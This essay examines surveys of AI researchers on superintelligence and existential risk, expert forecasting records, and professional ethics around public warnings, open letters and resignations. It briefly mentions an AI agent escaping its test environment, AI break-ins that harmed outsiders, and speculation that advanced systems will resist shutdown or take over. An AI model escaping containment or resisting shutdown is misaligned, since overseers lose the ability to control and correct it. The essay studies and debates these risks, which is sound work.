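In 2016 a dispute broke out over what AI experts believed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had used surveys of researchers to estimate when human-level machines might arrive. Müller and Bostrom carried out the main survey in 2012 and 2013, and describe it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. But about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run, and people who attend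 a conference on artificial general intelligence probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do.

Etzioni thought he could find better people to ask. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a 41 percent response rate.

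| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that standard, 92.5 percent of respondents did not foresee superintelligence.

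Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell, who had answered the survey himself, replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected first that Etzioni had asked only about a date, so his poll could not show what anyone thought about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the threat, and more than half of their respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would have a bad or extremely bad effect.

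They also rejected the idea that a distant date means there is no danger. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" and was still worried, and Bostrom thought the median dates in his surveys were probably too early. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore climate change. They argued that his results agreed with Bostrom's, since most of Bostrom's respondents had also put an even chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, and that Etzioni could just as well have written that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

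In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He thought all three of them agreed that scientists should assess the risk using data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years", and said of their remaining differences that "time will tell".

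Dafoe and Russell were right about that step, which was the basis of the headline. Their own evidence is weaker than they made it sound. A 15 percent chance of an effect that is "on balance bad" is much less serious than a 15 percent chance of extinction, and the group they cite had at most 100 members. Their alternative headline was presumably a joke, but it overreaches as well, because "more than 25 years" was also the best available answer for someone who thought superintelligence likely but not certain in the distant future. Etzioni improved on the earlier survey in one respect, by asking established researchers who had not been selected for their interest in AGI. His poll is reasonable evidence that in 2016 few leading AI researchers expected superintelligence soon.

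### Later surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of surveys. In October 2023 its researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both groups were to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines.

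The organisation repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10 percent of 19,874 invitations received a reply and that the analysis covers 1,580 people. The table shows the date by which respondents as a group gave each event a 50 percent chance of being feasible.

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
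|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Other researchers found similar forecasts before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

In 2023 some respondents also judged Good's argument. The median respondent saw an even chance that, once AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10 percent within two years of reaching human level and 60 percent within thirty years. These researchers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but on the whole they did not expect one.

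In 2024 the median AI researcher surveyed gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5 percent in 2023. Asked what pace of progress they would feel best about, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent unchanged. The 2023 survey described Russell's worry that a very capable machine would do exactly what people asked for and not what they wanted, and 54 percent of respondents called this at least a very important problem. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, so many researchers accept that the subject matters without concluding that they should change their own work.

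In a survey for AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. More than half of them thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, but 22 percent thought it already existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 70 percent thought superintelligence needed a breakthrough.

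Only 13 percent of the Cybernews respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away, compared with 67.5 percent of the AAAI fellows Etzioni polled. Opinion has probably changed a lot in ten years, but the two polls are hard to compare because Cybernews accepted people whose only publications were preprints, a much lower standard than an AAAI fellowship.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and thought others had overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

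Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. The table shows the percentage who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems act as people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
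| Empirical risk minimization | A standard idea in machine learning theory | 43% |

(Field also says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, which cannot be right if 37 percent knew at least a little about it.)

The people who worried least were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field suggests that better teaching of the concepts would help, but the lack of worry may explain the unfamiliarity, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about ten people in his sample were safety researchers, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship programme to which he belonged. Researchers can also reject the idea that machines will resist being switched off even if they don't know the technical name for it. After all, 43 percent of the sample were unfamiliar with a standard term from their own field.

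Computer scientists cannot have weighed arguments about superintelligence that they have never encountered. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Most of the answers therefore came from people who understand the technology but had not thought extensively about this question.

Experts in different clusters also agree on some points. In Field's sample, 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent because AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI.

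### Who answers, and to which question

Non-response is a serious problem for all these surveys. In 2024 about 760 people put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. They were 51 percent of those who answered, but only about 4 percent of those AI Impacts had contacted. If nothing were known about the people who did not answer, the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 96 percent.

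In *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to think the people who answered resemble those who didn't. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5 percent.

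Some people refuse to answer because of their opinions. Dietterich told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. A small informal poll suggested to Grace that such refusals might account for a tenth of non-respondents, though she doubts it. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If a tenth of non-respondents refused for this reason and would all have put the risk below 5 percent, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, including the non-respondents would lower the figure only to about 53 percent.

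Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, did not take part in the AI Impacts survey because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted more junior people, who have less email to answer or are keen to be heard, although Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extreme risk. Her complaint about venues is harder to answer, because AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics, who may well be less concerned about extinction and more about discrimination. It also reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Their staff probably expect faster progress, so the two gaps may partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much.

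The wording of the question has a larger effect than any of this. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, so the two columns of dates in the AI Impacts table should be almost the same. They differ by at least 56 years in every survey, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of difficulties.

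Even for the same event, forecasts depend on how the question is framed. The researchers asked half the respondents for the probability that machines would be able to do every task by certain dates, and the other half for the dates at which that probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The 50 percent point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's.

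Answers to questions about danger also depend on how the questions are asked. The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not say how it would happen. Portfolio describes a separate survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name their main concern in their own words, and only 3 percent named existential risk. A person can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10 percent chance and worry more about something else. But headlines based on the two surveys could give readers opposite ideas of what researchers think.

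### The forecasting record

Early AI researchers were much too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine, made the same year, also failed.

Recent errors have often gone the other way, most clearly in mathematics. In 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem, which put the mathematics no earlier than about 2043. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) notes that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was announced in September 2026. Mathematicians have not finished checking it, but AI had produced publishable results before the announcement.

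The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions and later measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. In a 2026 report, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts did on 71 percent of the questions, according to Portfolio.

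This doesn't show that the experts' dates for AGI are too late. In June 2026 the institute reported that, if AGI arrives this century, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Its definition of AGI requires a machine to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Models could do better on benchmarks than the experts predicted and still take decades to meet that standard.

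In each new AI Impacts survey, the predicted date for machines being able to do every task has moved earlier, by 1, 13 and 5 years. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should be about as likely to move their dates later as earlier, so a run of changes in one direction suggests that respondents have been slow to react. But three changes are not many, and for 15 of 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2023 gave later dates. Researchers in 2016 seem to have expected many particular achievements too soon, even if they expected general progress too late.

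Etzioni's respondents were right about the one part of their forecast that anyone can check. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without a machine that met his definition. About 6 percent of the Cybernews respondents, however, think superintelligence already exists. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a much bolder prediction that can soon be checked, a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project. According to its title, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All".

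### How much weight expert opinion can bear

Large samples make these surveys look more reliable than they are. Averaging many answers cancels the errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors everyone shares. Suppose each researcher's predicted date is wrong by about 20 years for personal reasons and by another 15 because the whole field misjudges something. In the average of 1,500 answers, the personal errors shrink to about half a year, but the shared error is still 15 years. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations, so they probably share a good deal of error.

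A survey of AI researchers therefore gives little support to any particular date or probability. It is strong evidence, though, against the claims that AI researchers all dismiss existential risk or that they agree it is high. Grace thinks this is a large part of the surveys' value, since people had often assumed that no one who worked on AI was worried.

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and would prefer to fund research on each risk and benefit. He is right that such research would be more informative than another poll. Until it exists, governments still have to decide whether to regulate AI and how urgently, which requires assumptions about the future. They will make better assumptions if the people who understand the technology tell them which ones are unreliable.

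A poor forecasting record is a good reason not to announce a date with confidence, whether 2027 or "not this century". There is still little reason to say nothing, because the public also needs to know how uncertain the experts are. A computer scientist can give a wide range and say which parts rest on her own work and which are guesses about economics or politics. She can also name a result that would change her mind, such as a measured speed-up in AI research that persists for several years. Such a statement stays within her competence, as professional codes require.

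## What professional norms require

Computer scientists who comment on superintelligence, whichever side they take, still have to decide how to do it. The profession's best-known rules are in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018).

### The ACM Code and machines nobody has built

The ACM Code of Ethics asks computing professionals to avoid harm, be honest, evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly, work only within their competence, and help the public understand computing. With an ordinary system, such as a hospital's record software, a competent engineer can meet these duties together by testing the software and telling the hospital what is wrong with it. If nobody has built the machine yet, she has nothing to test, and the duties start to conflict.

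The norms on competence and public understanding conflict most obviously. Nobody is fully competent to evaluate a superintelligence, so on a strict reading of the competence norm, nobody should try. But ACM also wants professionals to correct misleading information about computing, which they can't do if they stay silent. The rule on honesty suggests how to reconcile the two. *The ACM Code of Ethics* says professionals should be honest about "any limitations in their competence to complete a task". So a security researcher can explain how an AI agent left its test environment, and add that she is only guessing what a smarter agent would do.

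Professionals should also report signs of danger, and blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, but the ACM warns that careless reports can themselves do harm. An engineer can usually check a suspicion about hospital software in a few days, but she might have to wait decades to be sure of one about superintelligence. She therefore has to speak early and admit her uncertainty, or risk speaking too late.

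The rule closest to the subject concerns machine learning. As Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes it, people who cannot reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess those risks often as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. The rule made sense in 2018, but AI systems can now do harm before their release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and the rule does not cover that period. The general duty to avoid harm does, but it is much less specific.

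ACM can discipline only its own members. It offers its Code of Ethics as a guide to judgement rather than an algorithm, so two members could follow it honestly and still disagree about whether to sign a letter on superintelligence.

### Parnas and Star Wars

In March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars, was supposed to use computers to detect, track and shoot down missiles. Two years later, its managers invited David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked for the US Navy, to join an advisory panel on the programme's computing problems. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the panel paid $1,000 a day.

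Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. Journals soon published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

1. To make missiles obsolete, people would need very high confidence that the software would work when called upon.
2. Engineers gain that kind of confidence in a large program only by testing it in realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong.
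3. Nobody could test this program realistically before a nuclear war, or repair it during one.
4. Therefore nobody could justifiably trust it.

Premise 2 rests on a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer slightly increases the voltage in an analog circuit, the output changes slightly, so she can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. In a program, a tiny change in the input can produce completely different behaviour, and there are too many states to test them all. Parnas had seen how the armed forces coped with the resulting bugs. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to repair software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. In separate essays he explained why he did not expect AI, automatic programming or mathematical proofs of correctness to solve the problem.

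Parnas believed that professionals remain responsible for their actions even when someone else sets the task. In his view, they cannot ignore ethical questions and must make sure they are solving the real problem, not just pleasing their superiors. A panel on SDI's computing problems could have listed interesting research topics for years whether or not the system could ever work. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas said that scientists who knew Reagan's system wasn't real kept telling him "but it is good for my laboratory". He answers them in his eighth essay, where he argues that military money is an inefficient way to pay for computing research.

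The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reports that others thought he had acted too hastily, since the concept was still undeveloped and the panel existed to explore its problems. In a harsher letter drafted that July, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1985) complained that scientists who said the software could not be made reliable were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI.

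McCarthy's charge does not fit Parnas well. Parnas had told readers that his judgement rested on more than 20 years of software research, including more than eight on real-time software for military aircraft. He also said he had not objected to defence work in the past, and he kept politics out of the essays. In the 1987 interview he discussed politics at length, arguing that SDI would provoke an arms race and that Canada needed different allies. A reader could reject those political views and still accept his argument about testing.

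Nobody ever built the system Reagan described, so Parnas's judgement was never tested. His example still shows that a specialist can responsibly assess a machine that doesn't exist, at least if somebody has stated what it must do. SDI's planners had stated, for instance, that the software must tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets, but nobody has a comparable specification for a superintelligence.

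His argument applies best to promises of safety. If a company claimed that its future superintelligence would certainly stay under control, a critic could reply, as Parnas did about SDI, that the first realistic test would be actual use. Parnas claimed only that people could not justify trusting the software, so his argument does not show that such a machine would be dangerous. Unlike SDI's engineers, AI companies can learn from the faults of weaker systems, provided the dangerous behaviour appears in them.

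### Asilomar, 1975

In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, or spliced genes. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

AAAI's panel met at Asilomar in 2009, partly for the symbolism, since biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, had hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists', but they thought the two meetings shared only the general aim of social responsibility. The biologists had met during a moratorium, in a field that was changing fast, and the chairs saw no comparable urgency in AI.

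About five years later Selman gave two more differences. The DNA experiments had posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the public, and physical containment did much to reduce it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder. Face recognition already existed, and self-driving cars need autonomy as much as weapons do. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on what a system can do, or a separate program that monitors it while it runs.

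Some of these differences have shrunk. Few people in 2026 would call the pace of AI disappointing, and the break-ins showed that an experiment can harm outsiders. Containment might now help, though the break-ins also showed how badly it can fail. Selman's point about underlying technologies still holds, because a model can use the same coding skill to attack a network or repair it.

A difference in who does the research probably matters more. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health could turn their recommendations into conditions of funding. Competing companies do much of the most advanced AI research, and a meeting of professors cannot bind them. The biologists are still a good model for noticing a risk in one's own work, pausing, and proposing detailed rules, but their success is weaker evidence of whether such rules would hold in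 AI.

### Giving a speaker a platform

Conitzer reported that researchers objected to Bostrom's talk at AAAI's 2016 conference in Phoenix. They presumably reasoned that outsiders take an invitation as a sign of scientific merit, and that Bostrom's claims lacked the data to justify one.

Outsiders do sometimes make this inference. A journalist may not know, as researchers do, that an invited talk has not been peer reviewed. But the same objection would apply to much of what conferences discuss. A panel on AI and unemployment, like the one that followed Bostrom's talk, also has to speculate about the future. Because Bostrom spoke, Etzioni, Dietterich and Vardi could state their objections in front of the people best able to judge them.

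Organisers can avoid most of the harm by presenting the talk as one person's argument, inviting a critic to reply and leaving time for questions. The organisers in Phoenix did fairly well by that standard. Hofstadter did worse with his symposium in 2000, because he invited nobody who thought intelligent machines were impossible.

Guests at events on speculative AI topics must also decide whether to engage. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an event that October, run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where the author's working group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and decided not to take part. The others went ahead after being assured that nobody had rigged the outcome. They filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security holes to ensuring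 the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

A person who refuses to take part avoids appearing to endorse a plan he rejects. But the members who stayed learned that they disagreed because they had been imagining different outcomes. Some pictured today's AI with stronger hacking and theorem-proving skills. Others pictured machines that run factories, or machines whose thinking people could not follow at all.

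Conitzer's own attitude had changed by then. At an Asilomar event in 2017, a stranger took him aback by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He still finds academics more cautious than others about the future, but he thinks AI can now do so much that the subject requires less speculation.

### What a signature asserts

Researchers more often engage with these claims by signing open letters, and four of these show how different the commitments can be. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2015 and 2025 letters, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised the 2023 statement.

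| Letter | What the signatories asked for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | AI researchers including Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, along with Hawking and Musk |
| May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Researchers including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
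| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, with public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |
| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies |

Signing the 2015 letter committed a researcher to very little. Dietterich signed it and, without contradicting himself, publicly doubted a year later that an intelligence explosion would happen. The 2023 statement implies that the risk of extinction is large enough to matter but gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both sign. Signing the 2025 statement requires much more, because a signatory has to believe that a ban would be better than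 the alternatives, which is a judgement about politics as well as computing. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2025 statement.

The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is the most carefully hedged. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people can understand or control, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

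Some news coverage quickly lost that distinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported a request for tools to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary. On the same day, CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the US government to slow the pace. People who sign a short letter should expect this and consider whether they would also accept being associated with the headline.

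The careful wording also hid disagreement. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, one OpenAI signatory opposed stopping AI development, while another, Micah Carroll, thought people might soon want an indefinite ban. Their colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of the recent hacking incidents, while many signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. His objection is about honesty, since a sentence can be true on both readings and still mislead the public about what the signatories fear. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signatories.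 Signatories could reduce the problem by publishing their own reasons, as many did.

The signatures also show that many insiders are worried, but not what share of them. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). An early tally that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed, or about 4 percent overall. The other 96 percent did not necessarily disagree, since many may not have seen the letter in time and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

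### A paper instead of a letter

Two months later, two of the signatories, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which makes a similar case at length. The paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz, and Horvitz had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel.

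The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and it focuses on one that comes from software alone. It then grades the evidence on each possible obstacle. It judges that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, calls the evidence on computing power mixed, and states that it has no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs.

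Readers can check the reasoning behind these conclusions. The main quantity is the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, this number acts as the feedback strength *g*, so progress accelerates if it is above 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6, and nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

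The notes give 90 percent intervals for the three estimates of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The conclusion is uncertain, since two of the three intervals include values at which progress would fade. Chan and colleagues also explain that the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes the estimates too high, and that other omissions could make them too low. These details let a sceptic see which numbers to dispute, and the 2023 statement includes no such details.

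A co-author vouches for a whole argument, which is a bigger commitment than signing a paragraph, though it's unlikely that all 22 co-authors checked every equation. Besides computer scientists, the group includes the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, whose expertise helps when the paper discusses government and war.

The paper has at least one easily fixed flaw. It states that the share of Anthropic's research "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision" had reached 26 percent by August. Anthropic's term was "leads", and, as Naam noted, the company's data show no work that Claude completed autonomously. "Led by AI under human supervision" would be more accurate.

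### Warning, resigning and selling

Pachocki and Clark warn about an intelligence explosion while their companies try to automate AI research. Critics conclude that the two don't believe the warning, or that it serves as advertising. Many insiders reply that if their company stopped, others would carry on.

Conitzer examines that reply with a simple game-theoretic model. Two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains 1 unit of benefit, and each start does expected damage to both companies. The table shows one company's net benefit if that damage is 1.5 units.

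| The company's choice | If the other starts | If the other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start, when a second start doubles the damage | −2 | −0.5 |
| Start, when a second start adds no damage | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hold back | −1.5 | 0 |

The excuse fails if a second start doubles the damage, because starting then leaves a company worse off even when its rival has already started. If a second start adds no damage, the excuse works once the rival has started, but both companies would be better off if neither did. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours lighting candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither can save the house by stopping alone, but it would be crazy for both to continue.

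When the dangers are smaller, the incentives change to those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each start does only 0.75 of damage and the damage adds up, each company gains by starting, whatever the other does, but both lose 0.5 if both start.

"Others would do it anyway" is sometimes a good reason for one company to continue, but when it is, the people who give it also have a strong reason to support an agreement. Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acted consistently with this. The model leaves out the argument that a careful company might build a safer system than its rivals would. An employee who relies on that argument should be able to say what evidence would persuade her that her company is no longer more careful than its rivals.

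An executive can do more than an engineer, so people can fairly judge him by what he does. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI paused its own model training. An engineer can object internally, refuse a task, sign a letter or leave, but she cannot pause a company.

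Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and posted that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post went viral. A person who gives up a well-paid job probably means what he says, but he can still be mistaken. Parnas also took a risk when he resigned, since he expected to lose all his military contracts (to his surprise, he didn't). But he sent out his arguments along with his conclusion, and readers could check them without security clearance. A short post gives readers much less to check. People who leave AI companies may also be unable to publish their best evidence, because ACM, like most employers, expects professionals to protect confidential information. The Code makes an exception for evidence of violations of the law or the Code, but that evidence should go to the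 appropriate authorities, not to the public.

Executives who dismiss the danger have interests too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, would probably sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down. Under the ACM Code, professionals should be forthright about conflicts of interest. Huang hardly needs to disclose his, since everyone knows what Nvidia sells, but that also makes his word alone weak evidence, so he owes listeners an argument. Disclosure matters more when the interest is harder to see, as with a professor's consulting contract or research grant. Conitzer told his readers in 2016 that the Future of Life Institute had funded him.

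### Rules that both sides could accept

Most people in this dispute could probably accept five rules for public statements, because none of them depends on whether superintelligence is near.

1. Define the claim.
2. State how confident you are, and why.
3. Disclose your interests.
4. Separate what you found from what you think.
5. Correct your errors.

The first is harder than it looks. Conitzer's working group had to ask whether "recursive self-improvement" includes processes in which people still do some of the steps, as already happens, or in which they only approve what the AI proposes.

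Conitzer also gives a good example of the fourth. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, although the new model was far weaker than the system that built it. He adds that this result doesn't show that AI can invent radically new ideas or build a better successor.

The extinction statement of May 2023 only partly follows these rules. "Extinction" is clear enough, but "global priority" could mean a research budget or a treaty. The signatories gave no probability and no reasons. They did list their positions, so readers could see that some of them ran AI companies, and they presented the statement as a recommendation, not a finding. A signatory could have met the rules by adding something like: "I put the risk at about 5 percent this century, mainly because nobody knows how to control a machine smarter than its makers.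 This is a judgement, not a measurement, and I own shares in an AI company."

BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, organised an open letter on the other side that July. More than 1,300 people signed its declaration that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about its development. Improve the News' *Open Letter* summarises the case for this view, which is that people should focus more on tangible harms and benefits and less on apocalyptic predictions.

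The BCS signatories gave no probability either, and their statement needed one more than the other did, because "not a threat" is a stronger claim than "a risk". Someone who thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of ending humanity could honestly sign a statement calling it a risk, but not one saying it is not a threat. The condition about right decisions also weakens the claim considerably, since most people who fear extinction agree that good enough decisions would prevent it. BCS had an interest too, because it called for professional standards in AI work and sets such standards itself. A signatory could have written: "I put the risk below one in a thousand this century, because I expect people to notice dangerous systems and switch them off in time. I would change my mind if a system kept running for weeks after its owners tried to stop it."
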